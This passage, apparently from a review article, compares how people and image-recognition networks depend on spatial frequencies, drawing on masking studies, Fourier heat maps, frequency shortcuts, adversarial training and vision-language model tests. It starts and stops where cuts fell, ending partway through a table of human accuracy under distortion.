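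The new analysis also moves the centre of the human channel from about 40 cycles per image to between 14 and 19. A better fit is unlikely to explain the whole shift, because people in the 2023 data still scored above 50 percent under the strongest noise at 14 cycles per image. Part of the shift may come from how the noise bands were labelled. Both papers list the same seven centres, but the 2023 supplement also describes the top band as running from 112 to 224 cycles per image, which would put its centre well above 112. If the 2023 labels were an octave too high, the old centre would become 20 and the two results would nearly agree.

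Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, use the older position of the human channel, 28 to 56 cycles per image, but they measure the networks' reliance on spatial frequencies from the spectra of adversarial perturbations. If the older position is wrong by an octave, they steered their networks towards the wrong band.

The width of the channel also depends on the image's background. Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024), in *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, ran the 16-category task with and without the background behind each object. Removing it widened the median channel from one octave to roughly 1.5. They had predicted this, reasoning that people separate an object from its surroundings partly by using frequencies that the surroundings lack, so more of the object's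 frequencies become useful when the background is removed.

The 2026 study also looked for the channel in the brain. Ten people viewed ten photographs in a scanner, with noise added in the same seven bands. They watched for a colour change at the centre of the screen and weren't asked to recognize anything. A program then predicted from their brain activity which photograph they had seen. The noise that disrupted these predictions covered about two octaves in every area tested, from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the ventral temporal cortex, which responds to categories such as faces and places.

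The brain's response to noise alone, by contrast, widened from two octaves in V1 to five in the ventral temporal cortex. It also took eight times as much noise power to halve decoding accuracy in the ventral temporal cortex as in V1. The 2026 study concludes that V1 sets the width of the channel and that later areas make the signal more tolerant of noise. A narrow band in V1 would explain why people show a narrow band for both letters and photographs. But the decoding program only had to distinguish ten particular pictures, which is easier than recognizing any duck as a bird, so the match with behaviour may be partly a coincidence.

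### Larger models and richer training data

The networks tested in 2023 were mostly trained on ImageNet's standard set of 1,000 categories. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, repeated the test on more than 1,200 models, including many larger and more recent ones. Larger models and models trained on ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 categories, tended to have narrower channels. Several models had channels close to the human width.

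The case studies compare large vision transformers trained in different ways. Some include CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions. BEiT learns partly by filling in hidden patches of a picture, and BEiT-V2 uses CLIP to describe what those patches should contain.

| Network | Training | Bandwidth (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet-22K, then 1,000 categories | 3.51 |
| BEiT | ImageNet-22K, then 1,000 categories | 2.56 |
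| BEiT-V2 | 1,000 categories | 2.11 |
| BEiT-V2 | ImageNet-22K, then 1,000 categories | 0.83 |
| OpenCLIP | captions only | 2.89 |
| OpenCLIP | captions, then 1,000 categories | 3.75 |
| OpenCLIP | captions, then 12,000 categories, then 1,000 | 2.50 |

The best evidence that richer labels narrow the channel comes from the two versions of BEiT-V2, which have the same design and differ in whether they trained on ImageNet-22K. OpenCLIP provides further evidence, because its channel widened after further training on 1,000 categories alone but narrowed when training on 12,000 categories came first. But the ordinary ViT-L also trained on ImageNet-22K, and its channel was 3.5 octaves wide, so training on more categories is not enough by itself to produce a narrow channel.

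Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues extend their trend line for model size and predict that a model with about 31 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) would reach the human width. This prediction deserves little weight. The line is fitted to models that differ in design, training method and data, and larger models have often had more data, so it can't isolate the effect of size. It also gives no reason for channels to stop narrowing at one octave, the human width. Size isn't the deciding factor in their own results, since BEiT-V2 has only about 0.3 billion parameters and already has a narrower channel than people.

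BEiT-V2's bandwidth of 0.83 octaves was measured with the 2023 procedure, so it too is affected by overall tolerance to noise. Large models with rich training data usually cope better with noise of every kind, which alone would make their channels look narrower. The result shows that BEiT-V2, like people, withstood strong noise in most bands, but not that the two use the same features within the remaining band.

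### Low contrast and adversarial training

Subramanian and colleagues tested ten versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in adversarial training, from none to training against strong attacks. They report that the channel widened as the attacks grew stronger, making it less like the human channel. This training makes a network resist small targeted changes to its input, but by this measure it also makes the network vulnerable to random noise over a wider range of frequencies.

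Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, objected that adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures even without noise. If a network's accuracy without noise is barely above the 50 percent threshold, even very faint noise in any band pushes it below, and the network appears sensitive to noise in every band. Three of the ten versions, those trained against the strongest attacks, started below 50 percent, so the original test could not be used on them.

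They therefore divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on the low-contrast pictures without noise, so a network that starts at 40 percent reaches its threshold at 20 percent. They also used all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in every condition, instead of about 31, and scored answers against all 1,000 categories. This harder task makes normalization essential. Without normalization, the curve fitted to an ordinary ResNet-50 was 11,295 octaves wide, an artifact of the network's accuracy being below 50 percent throughout.

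Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50s with different training, including the adversarially trained versions from the 2023 study. In their results table, the adversarially trained networks have bandwidths of 5.7 to 10.5 octaves, including the widest of all, while the original ResNet-50 is at 5.7 and versions trained with newer recipes are at 3.7 to 4.7. Their text states the opposite, that the adversarially trained networks accumulate among those with the lowest bandwidth. This is probably a slip, since they also conclude that narrow channels go with better performance on most tests but not with adversarial robustness, which fits the table.

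| Attack strength in training | Bandwidth in 2023 (octaves) | Normalized bandwidth in 2024 (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.03 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 6.0, though also listed as excluded | 7.9 |
| 3 | excluded | 7.5 |
| 5 | excluded | 7.9 |

In both studies, strong adversarial training widens the channel. Weak training has little effect, though in the 2023 fits the channel narrows slightly before it widens. The seven bands cover only seven octaves, so bandwidths of 7.5 or 7.9 octaves mean little more than that the network is sensitive in every band.

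Normalization corrects for a low starting score but not for every effect of low contrast, because a network that barely detects the object has less signal to set against the noise. This would matter if the networks vulnerable over the widest range were also the most easily disrupted. However, in the normalized results, the networks trained against the strongest attacks had a lower peak sensitivity than the ordinary ResNet-50, meaning that they tolerated more noise in their most vulnerable band, yet they were vulnerable over a wider range. General weakness would not produce that combination, so the widening seems real. Gavrikov and Keuper distrust the peak-sensitivity measure because most networks have the same value, which limits this argument.

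A single network's bandwidth also depends heavily on the version of the test. Gavrikov and Keuper found no correlation between their networks' bandwidths on 16 categories and on 1,000. Subramanian and colleagues had tried contrast normalization on some of their networks and reported very similar channels, so the number of categories may matter more than the normalization.

### A comparison with ideal observers

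A network might be sensitive to more frequencies than people because it extracts useful information from more of them, in which case its wide channel would not be a defect. Peiris and colleagues tested this in 2026 by comparing 18 networks, each from a different design family, with five ideal observers on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

The networks' critical bands were about two octaves wide on average. That is well below the four octaves typical of the 2023 study and not far from the 1.5 octaves in the new analysis of human data, although the measurements used different tasks. The ideal observers were most sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies, and their sensitivity fell off as roughly 1/f, so they had no band with a peak in the middle of the spectrum.

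The networks make too little use of low frequencies, which counts against the idea that their channels are wide because they use everything available. They also waste most of what they do use. Peiris and colleagues put the networks' efficiency in white noise at about 0.00007. If efficiency is defined as usual, by comparing the signal energy each observer needs, an ideal observer would need only about 1/14,000 of the energy the networks required.

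People also leave information unused. The 2026 brain-imaging study notes that an observer limited to two octaves is sub-optimal, because an ideal one would combine every available frequency. The study suggests that human vision gives up information in return for robustness. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the narrow band could also be a by-product of how V1 is built, with no benefit for recognition.

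### Viewing conditions, categories and filtered pictures

The online participants chose their own viewing distance. In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) controlled this by showing seven people similar pictures through apertures of 3, 6 and 12 degrees. The channel was again about 1.5 octaves wide, and its centre followed the 2/3 power rule found for letters. Under that rule, making a picture four times as wide raises the centre by two thirds of an octave in cycles per image. If one online participant sat twice as far away as another, their channel centres would differ by only a third of an octave, too little to undermine the 2023 result.

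Yancy and colleagues also showed each picture for 200 milliseconds. With unlimited viewing, the online participants could have studied a noisy picture until they found an undamaged part, whereas most networks process it in a single pass. The bandwidth was similar at 200 milliseconds, which suggests that extra time doesn't create the narrow channel, although it may help people tolerate more noise.

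The choice of categories is a more serious limit. The 16 labels are mostly basic-level names, and people in these masking experiments never had to tell a duck from a pigeon or an animal from a vehicle. The filtering results suggest that the channel would shift towards higher frequencies for telling ducks from pigeons, since blur harms that kind of distinction most. The tests on networks with 1,000 categories include many subordinate ones, such as breeds of dog, but there are no human results to compare them with, because people can't easily learn 1,000 labels for an experiment.

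Masking and filtering also produce different results in people, and research on letters may explain why. Scharff and Ahumada (2002), in *Identification of filtered letters in filtered noise*, distinguish experiments by what the researchers filtered. Solomon and Pelli filtered only the noise. Parish and Sperling (1991), in *Object spatial frequencies, retinal spatial frequencies, noise*, filtered the letters and the noise in the same way, so people had to identify each letter from a single band.

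Oruc and Landy point out a puzzle in *Letter identification*. Every band contains enough information to identify letters, and people use each band about equally efficiently when they see it alone. Yet when they see the whole letter, noise impairs identification only if it falls within a narrow range of frequencies. The first result shows how well people can use a band on its own, and the second shows which band they use when all are available.

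Young and Smithson note in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions* that filtering out part of a letter's spectrum, without changing the letter's size, also alters the channel that masking measures. A person looking at a blurred duck may therefore rely on frequencies that they would ignore in a sharp photograph.

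## What Fourier tests show about deep networks

The frequencies a deep network can learn from are not always the ones it uses when given an unfiltered image, and the same is true of people identifying letters.

### Learning from one end of the spectrum

Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. The networks had to choose among 1,000 labels, so guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time. They chose the right label more than 30 percent of the time when low-pass filtering had turned the pictures into simple blobs of colour, and 50 percent of the time when high-pass filtering had made the pictures nearly invisible to people.

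Milder low-pass filtering lowered accuracy surprisingly little. A network given only a central square of the spectrum, with no grating of more than 22 cycles across or down the image, scored 71 percent, compared with 76 percent for a network given the full spectrum. The square contains 4 percent of the gratings and lies almost entirely below the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so coarse structure and colour together probably carry much subordinate-level information, although an average over 1,000 categories could hide larger losses on the breeds.

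A network trained on unfiltered pictures may not make full use of their low frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet categories. Its accuracy fell from 85 to 54 percent when the test pictures kept only frequencies up to 20 cycles per image. A network penalized during training for sensitivity to higher frequencies scored 68 percent on the same test. Training on one band doesn't prepare a network for unfiltered pictures either. They also trained a network on high-pass versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. Its accuracy on unfiltered pictures was about 15 percent, where guessing gives 10.

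Haohan Wang and three co-authors published *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* in 2020. According to Krishnamachari and colleagues, Wang's team compared standard and adversarially trained networks on band-pass pictures. The team also proposed smoothing the networks' convolution filters to shift sensitivity towards low frequencies, but Krishnamachari and colleagues object that later layers can undo the smoothing.

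### Frequency shortcuts for single categories

A network may use different frequencies for different categories, which overall accuracy can't show. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), a different group from the 2020 one, looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough to trigger one label. They call these sets frequency shortcuts.

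Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet categories. For each category, they removed one frequency at a time from its pictures and measured how much the network's loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) rose. They kept the 5 percent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, deleted the others from all the test pictures and ran the network again. If zebras still get the label "zebra", the remaining frequencies are enough to recognize them. If pictures of other things now get that label too, the network apparently treats those frequencies as a sign of a zebra.

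The network recognized 80 percent of zebras this way, and it labeled 12 percent of the other pictures "zebra", up from 0.2 percent without filtering. It also labeled an intact photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. Shortcuts can also rely on shape. After training on pictures with replaced textures, the same type of network learned a shape-based shortcut for Siamese cats. Shortcuts can involve high frequencies too. Networks that learn to predict continuous values tend to fit low frequencies first, but networks trained to classify synthetic pictures first learned the category with the most distinctive frequencies, even when those frequencies were the highest ones.

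Testing one frequency at a time is slow and misses sets of frequencies that only work together. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, estimated that the 2023 method would take 354 days on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Their search took about nine days. It cuts the spectrum into large patches, repeatedly keeps a random 60 percent of them, and finds which selections give the lowest loss for each category. It then repeats this inside the best selections with smaller patches. Six rounds leave 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, of the spectrum.

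On the ten-category task, the new search found several shortcuts that the old one had missed:

| Category | Recognized from 5% of frequencies, 2023 method | Recognized from 5% of frequencies, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 8% | 88% |
| Ox | 2% | 90% |
| Frog | 14% | 78% |
| Container ship | 54% | 76% |
| Siamese cat | 80% | 98% |
| Zebra | 80% | 70% |
| Wagon | 0% | 0% |

The 2025 study also found shortcuts in two ResNets and two transformers trained on all 1,000 categories. The networks did better on categories with shortcuts than on those without when the test pictures were noisy, blurred or foggy, which keep much of their texture. They did worse on the categories with shortcuts when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys.

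The criterion behind these results is looser than the 2023 one, because it counts only how many pictures of the category keep their label. ResNet-18 recognized 94 percent of window screens from filtered pictures but only 66 percent from intact ones. One explanation is a strong shortcut. Another is that removing 95 percent of the frequencies makes any picture look like a mesh to the network. The rate of false alarms would help to decide between them. This rate can be high. In the 2023 study, the Siamese cat shortcut led the network to label 55 percent of the other pictures "Siamese cat". Even if the shortcut is real, the network may also use other frequencies in an intact picture.

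### One cell of a Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map tests a network on whole pictures by adding one grating at a time. Yin and colleagues define the altered picture as

X′ = X + r · v · U(i, j)

where X is the original, U(i, j) is a grating whose squared pixel values add up to 1, v is the strength of the noise, and r is randomly +1 or −1. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) gives the grating explicitly. In the notation used for images earlier, it is

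U(x, y) = A · cos[2π(ix/W + jy/H) − φ]

with A chosen to keep the total strength fixed.

Each cell of the map stands for one grating. Its distance from the centre gives the grating's frequency, lowest at the centre, and its direction gives the tilt. In an ImageNet map, the cell 20 columns to the right of the centre stands for a grating with 20 upright light-dark cycles, each about 11 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture. The cell 20 columns to the left stands for the same grating, so the map is symmetric. Yin and colleagues set v to 15.7, so the stripes raise or lower brightness by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They added the grating to every picture in the validation set, one colour channel at a time, and ran the network. The cell's colour shows the share of wrong answers. If a network errs on 24 percent of clean pictures and 60 percent of striped ones, the cell shows 60 percent.

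The added grating has the same strength in every cell, but the gratings that make up a photograph weaken with frequency, roughly as 1/f. A 20-cycle grating is therefore about ten times as strong, relative to the photograph, as a 2-cycle one. If the added grating weakened with frequency in the same way, the low-frequency cells would show more errors relative to the rest.

### Maps for three kinds of training

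Yin and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one with adversarial training. The standard network was highly sensitive to gratings added to the images, except at the lowest frequencies. The other two were much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest.

Yin and colleagues also added random noise only to the central three-by-three square of the spectrum, which contains gratings with at most one cycle in each direction. Such noise looks like gradual shading from one side of the picture to the other. The standard network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others. Noise training therefore made the network more vulnerable to very broad shading, at frequencies well below the cut-offs for "low" bands in most experiments on people.

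ImageNet networks showed the same contrast between standard and noise training. However, the main ImageNet maps stop at 31 cycles per image in each direction, although the pictures can hold 112. The frequencies that look high on these maps would therefore count as low or intermediate in experiments on people. Yin and colleagues also published full-spectrum maps for two networks, using stronger noise. Error was at least 95 percent in a large area around the centre, which suggests that coarse and intermediate gratings damage these networks' performance at least as much as the finest ones.

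### The trade-off between noise and fog

Networks with different weaknesses in the maps should make different errors on realistic distortions. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test pictures at five severities. The table gives accuracies in percent, and its last column is for a network that receives only low-pass pictures. AutoAugment is a training method that applies a varied mixture of image transformations.

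| Test pictures | Standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment | Low-pass input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 | 92 |
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 81 | 75 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 | 89 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 | 92 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 | 82 |
| Low contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 | 69 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 | 83 |

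Noise training raised accuracy on speckle noise from 70 to 92 percent, but cut it from 90 to 72 percent on fog and from 82 to 57 percent on low-contrast pictures. Average accuracy over all corruptions rose by 6 points, which hides these losses. A second summary score compares each network's errors on each corruption with those of the standard network, which scores 100, and lower is better. Noise training improved this score only to 98, partly because errors on fog nearly tripled, from 10 to 28 percent.

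To relate this to frequency, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean picture from its corrupted version and measured how much of the difference was high-frequency. Random noise and many blurs scored high, while fog and low contrast scored low. Across the 15 corruptions, noise training and adversarial training helped more as the high-frequency share rose. The cutoff for "high" was low, at roughly three cycles in each direction.

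They conclude that both methods teach a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. The network with low-pass input supports this. It was trained without noise, yet it too became more accurate on noise and blur and less accurate on fog and contrast. But its accuracy on speckle noise rose by only 5 points, compared with 21 for noise training, so ignoring fine detail explains only a small part of the gain from noise training on noisy images.

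Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same losses on larger pictures from their 25 ImageNet categories. Accuracy on fog was 45 percent for the standard network, 35 percent after noise training and 14 percent after adversarial training. But the network they penalized most strongly for sensitivity to high frequencies scored 47 percent on fog and also beat the standard network on low contrast. A network can therefore depend mainly on low frequencies without losing accuracy on fog.

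AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off. It improved on the standard network for every corruption except pixelation, even though its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on clean pictures and Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. Yin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the transformations. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) instead combines two networks, one robust to high-frequency corruptions and one to low-frequency ones.

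### Why noise with fog's spectrum doesn't protect against fog

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training a network on low-frequency noise did not protect it against fog. Yin and colleagues measured fog's average strength at every frequency and trained a network on random noise with the same strengths. The network became more robust to low-frequency gratings but less accurate in fog at all five severities. Accuracy fell from 96 to 91 percent in the mildest fog and from 74 to 46 percent in the most severe.

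The proposed explanation is that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones. This is plausible and explains why resistance to coarse noise is hard to learn, but not why that resistance didn't carry over to fog, which is also coarse.

The missing part is probably phase, because a spectrum doesn't record how the light and dark parts of the change line up with the picture. Contrast loss makes this clear, and fog causes contrast loss too. Lowering the contrast of a picture X to a fraction c, around its average brightness m, gives

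C(X) = m + c · (X − m)

so the change is

C(X) − X = −(1 − c) · (X − m)

This is a faint negative of the picture, with every edge in its original place. Random noise with the same spectrum looks like clouds unrelated to the picture. Learning to ignore such clouds doesn't train a network to recognize a faded picture of a duck, and may even teach it to ignore faint structure of every kind.

The formula also shows that "low-frequency corruption" is a misleading name for contrast loss. Contrast loss weakens every grating by the same factor, so the change has mostly low-frequency energy only because the original image does.

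### Where adversarial perturbations lie in the spectrum

Yin and colleagues also compared the spectra of adversarial perturbations. Perturbations for the standard network were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, while those for the adversarially trained network were concentrated mostly at low frequencies, much like the energy of a natural picture.

The reason is easiest to see from how common attacks work. They compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the change to each pixel that raises the loss fastest, and move the picture in that direction. Krishnamachari and colleagues prove that the Fourier transform of this gradient gives the loss's sensitivity to each grating. They summarize it as the share of the total at each frequency k:

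P(k) = Σ |G(u, v)|² over gratings with k cycles per image ÷ Σ |G(u, v)|² over all gratings

where G is the transformed gradient and the average brightness is left out. An attack that follows the gradient will put its energy where P(k) is large, and the measured spectra of attacks closely matched the networks' sensitivities. When the researchers used a training penalty to push a network's sensitivity into the middle frequencies, the attacks moved there too.

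Results differ between studies partly because the studies use different networks, pictures and attacks. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) used the DeepFool attack and compared two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and BiT, with a vision transformer (ViT).

| Study | Network | Measurement | Frequencies that dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | standard, CIFAR-10 | gradient attack | spread evenly |
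| Yin and colleagues | adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | gradient attack | low |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | standard, CIFAR-10 | gradient | high |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | standard, ImageNet | gradient | wide range, peak in the middle |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | standard, house numbers | gradient | low |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | adversarially trained, all three collections | gradient | low |
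| *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* | ResNet-50 and BiT, ImageNet | DeepFool attack | mostly low |
| *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* | ViT, ImageNet | DeepFool attack | nearly the whole spectrum |

The two results for standard CIFAR-10 networks may be the same finding measured in different ways. P(k) sums the energy of all gratings at a given frequency, and there are more gratings at higher frequencies, so a perturbation with equal energy in every grating looks high-frequency by this measure. The low-frequency result for ResNet-50 is harder to reconcile with the others and is probably due to the attack.

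Discarding high frequencies is not a general defence, because the heat maps show that a standard network makes errors under gratings at nearly every frequency, including many that a low-pass filter would keep. Finding a damaging grating doesn't require the network's gradients. With v set to 24, which changes brightness by at most 0.15, some single gratings cut ImageNet accuracy below 10 percent, while a person can still recognize the objects.

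Yin and colleagues seem to have overestimated how easily low-frequency attacks would fool standard ImageNet networks. Krishnamachari and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sharma and others in which attacks restricted to low frequencies did not easily fool these networks, although adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable in some settings. To exploit this, a defence would also have to filter out the intermediate frequencies and retrain the network on what is left. The new network would depend on low frequencies, and attacks would probably shift to those frequencies.

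### What this implies about people

Yin and colleagues did not test people. They called the high-pass pictures nearly invisible going by their appearance, and had to stretch the contrast to print them. A network receives exact pixel values and can learn to amplify a faint signal, whereas a person needs a minimum contrast to see anything. This probably explains much of the difference between networks and people, since people in the experiment by Perfetto and colleagues could sort high-pass scenes once contrast was equalized. But those people chose among only a few kinds of scene, so it is unclear how well people could do on the networks' task with visible pictures and similar training.

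The study has no human counterpart to the heat maps either. The nearest evidence is critical-band masking, in which people tolerated noise that disrupted ResNet-50 in several bands. That fits the broad sensitivity in the maps, but the masking test used different pictures and wider bands of noise. Researchers would need to show people the same gratings before concluding that the standard network's map shows what people ignore, or that the noise-trained network's map is closer to human vision.

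### Vision transformers

The early heat maps came from convolutional networks. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* repeated the test on three ImageNet networks and listed how errors were distributed over the cells:

| Share of cells with an error rate at or below the figure | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| 95% | 63.6% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

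The transformer looks far more robust than ResNet-50 across the spectrum, but BiT, which is also convolutional, comes much closer to the transformer than to ResNet-50. Both BiT and the transformer were trained on a larger collection before ImageNet, which the paper gives as a likely reason. The figures can't be ordinary error rates. The same paper reports that the transformer is 83 percent accurate on clean ImageNet pictures, and the resulting 17 percent error rate is higher than the figures for noisy pictures in most cells. The figures may count only the answers that changed when noise was added.

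*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found the opposite for a smaller transformer, ViT-B. Mapped with the same noise strength that Yin and colleagues used, it was highly sensitive to high frequencies. A modified training method made it more robust, especially at those frequencies. In the gradient measurements by Krishnamachari and colleagues, a vision transformer was likewise sensitive to intermediate and high frequencies. So replacing convolution with attention did not by itself remove the weakness, and training data and methods appear to matter more.

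This is compatible with earlier work, cited in *Beyond Compression* (2026), arguing that attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high frequencies as information passes through a transformer's layers. That claim is about patterns across the grid of image patches, each typically 14 or 16 pixels wide. The model can encode fine detail within a patch before any attention takes place.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

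Vision-language models answer questions about pictures by passing the output of an image encoder to a language model. Their broader training seems to help with common distortions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many corruptions but more affected by some, including noise, blur and snow. Most published Fourier tests use fairly small open models, so they provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

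In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how faint a pattern such models can detect. They showed the models noise confined to one band of spatial frequencies and asked, in 25 wordings, whether the picture contained a pattern. A model's threshold was the contrast at which it answered "yes" half the time. Most models needed more contrast than people at low frequencies, and some needed less at high ones. Correlations with the human sensitivity curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, with both extremes coming from Qwen2.5-VL models, the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

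Those curves depend on how the question is worded, and a model inclined to say "yes" will seem more sensitive than it is. They also measure detection, which differs from telling a duck from a pigeon. The researchers report that the curves still predict how models perform on filtered pictures and under adversarial attack.

The wording of a question can also affect how stable a model's answers about a picture are. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly the words of a question attended to each patch of the image, and took the Fourier transform of that attention map. They tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 78 distortions per picture. Padding a question with polite filler usually broadened the map's spectrum and made the model's answers more stable. More complex questions made the answers less stable. Answers also tended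 to be less stable when the attention spectrum overlapped more with the spectrum of the distortion, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.42.

High-frequency distortions caused the smallest changes in three of the four runs, which Bucarelli and colleagues present as a challenge to the idea that vision models are most vulnerable to such distortions. They warn that two of their noise operators have swapped names. Because of a mismatch in how the program orders frequencies, "LowBandNoise" adds high-frequency noise and "HighBandNoise" adds low-frequency noise. The error doesn't reverse the result, because the analyses use the measured spectra, but anyone who relies on the operators' names will reach the opposite conclusion.

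The challenge is also weak because only about 4 percent of the tests counted as high-frequency, equivalent to three of the 78 distortions. In addition, the study did not give all the distortions equal energy. Yin and colleagues did, which makes their comparison between frequencies fair. Unequal energy also affects the overlap measure, because a stronger distortion raises both the overlap and the instability.

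The attention spectrum also measures how attention varies across the picture, not how much image detail the model uses. A model could attend to one broad region and still use the finest details of the feathers inside it. On the main set of photographs, the attention map has 12 by 16 patches, so it can't represent more than 8 cycles across the picture. Its highest band is therefore far below 28 cycles per image, where the human channel begins according to the 2023 estimate.

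According to *HAFI-VLM* (2026), standard encoders keep nearly the same balance of frequencies across very different benchmarks, because they receive the image but not the question. If an encoder has weakened the detail that a question requires, the language model can't recover it. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) shows that such detail can matter, since removing only the highest frequencies from the image representation inside the language model selectively hurt one model design on reading text and charts. Neither result comes from a test of superordinate, basic and subordinate categories, so it is still unknown whether these models need finer detail for "duck" than for "animal".

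## How accurately people and networks recognize filtered and noisy images

The most direct way to compare people with networks is to give both the same distorted pictures and count the correct answers. In 2018, people did better on almost every distortion. By 2021, the best networks did better than people on most distortions, including noise, but not on blurred pictures.

### People and three networks in 2018

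*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, three convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The task had the same 16 categories as the 2023 masking study. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds at a width of 3 degrees. A 200-millisecond noise mask followed, to limit feedback in the brain, because these networks have no feedback. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category.

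The study covered twelve distortions and 82,880 trials, with three to six people in each experiment. The low-pass and high-pass filters were Gaussian, and the phase noise ranged up to ±180°. Uniform noise, a kind of white noise, was applied after the contrast was reduced to 30 percent. It added a random value between −w and w to every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

People and networks both became less accurate as the distortions grew stronger, but the networks' accuracy fell faster. People were slightly more accurate than the networks on images with phase noise, and their advantage was larger with uniform noise and with low-pass and high-pass filtering. In uniform noise of width w = 0.1, for example, people still named 75 percent of objects correctly. The networks did about as well as people only on images with minor colour changes, such as conversion to greyscale.

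The networks also chose a few categories disproportionately often. ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle in strong uniform noise, and as a dog or a bird in phase noise, while people still chose all 16 categories about equally often. The scoring may have favoured "dog", because it summed the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in a category, and ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. Geirhos and colleagues found that unequal category frequencies did not fully explain these biases.

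### Training on one kind of noise

Networks can learn to handle any of these distortions. In the 2018 study, versions of ResNet-50 trained from scratch on distorted pictures each beat people by a large margin on the distortion they had trained on, but the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

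Training networks on more kinds of image did not enable them to recognize images reliably under unfamiliar noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each scored only 11 to 14 percent on the noise it had not seen. Guessing gives about 6 percent, and a network trained on the same noise scored above 70 percent.

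Spatial frequency can't explain this failure, because both kinds of noise change each pixel independently and so have the flat spectrum of white noise. A network that had only learned to ignore fine detail should have handled both. These networks must have learned something narrower, perhaps the particular pixel values that each kind of noise produces. Similarly, training networks on noise with fog's spectrum didn't protect them against fog.

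Geirhos and colleagues expected people to do about equally well with the two kinds of noise, which look much alike. This is plausible but based on informal comparisons, since they collected no human data for salt-and-pepper noise.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of comparison into a public benchmark called model-vs-human. It keeps the 16 categories, the 200-millisecond exposure and the noise mask. Twelve of its 17 datasets use the earlier distortions. The other five contain sketches, outlines, silhouettes, pictures repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials, and several people saw each picture, so researchers can compare answers to individual images as well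 as averages.

How well people did at each strength of distortion can be worked out from a later analysis. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, tested human accuracy at every level against guessing. Each level of the four distortions below had 640 human answers, and with that number the published p-values correspond to roughly these accuracies:

| Distortion | About 60% correct | 35–40% correct | 10–20% correct | No better than guessing |
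|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass (σ of the blur) | 5–7 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 40 pixels |
| High-pass (σ of the blur subtracted) | 1 pixel | 0.7 pixels | 0.55 pixels | 0.45 pixels |
| Phase noise | not tested | ±120° | ±150° and ±180° | none |
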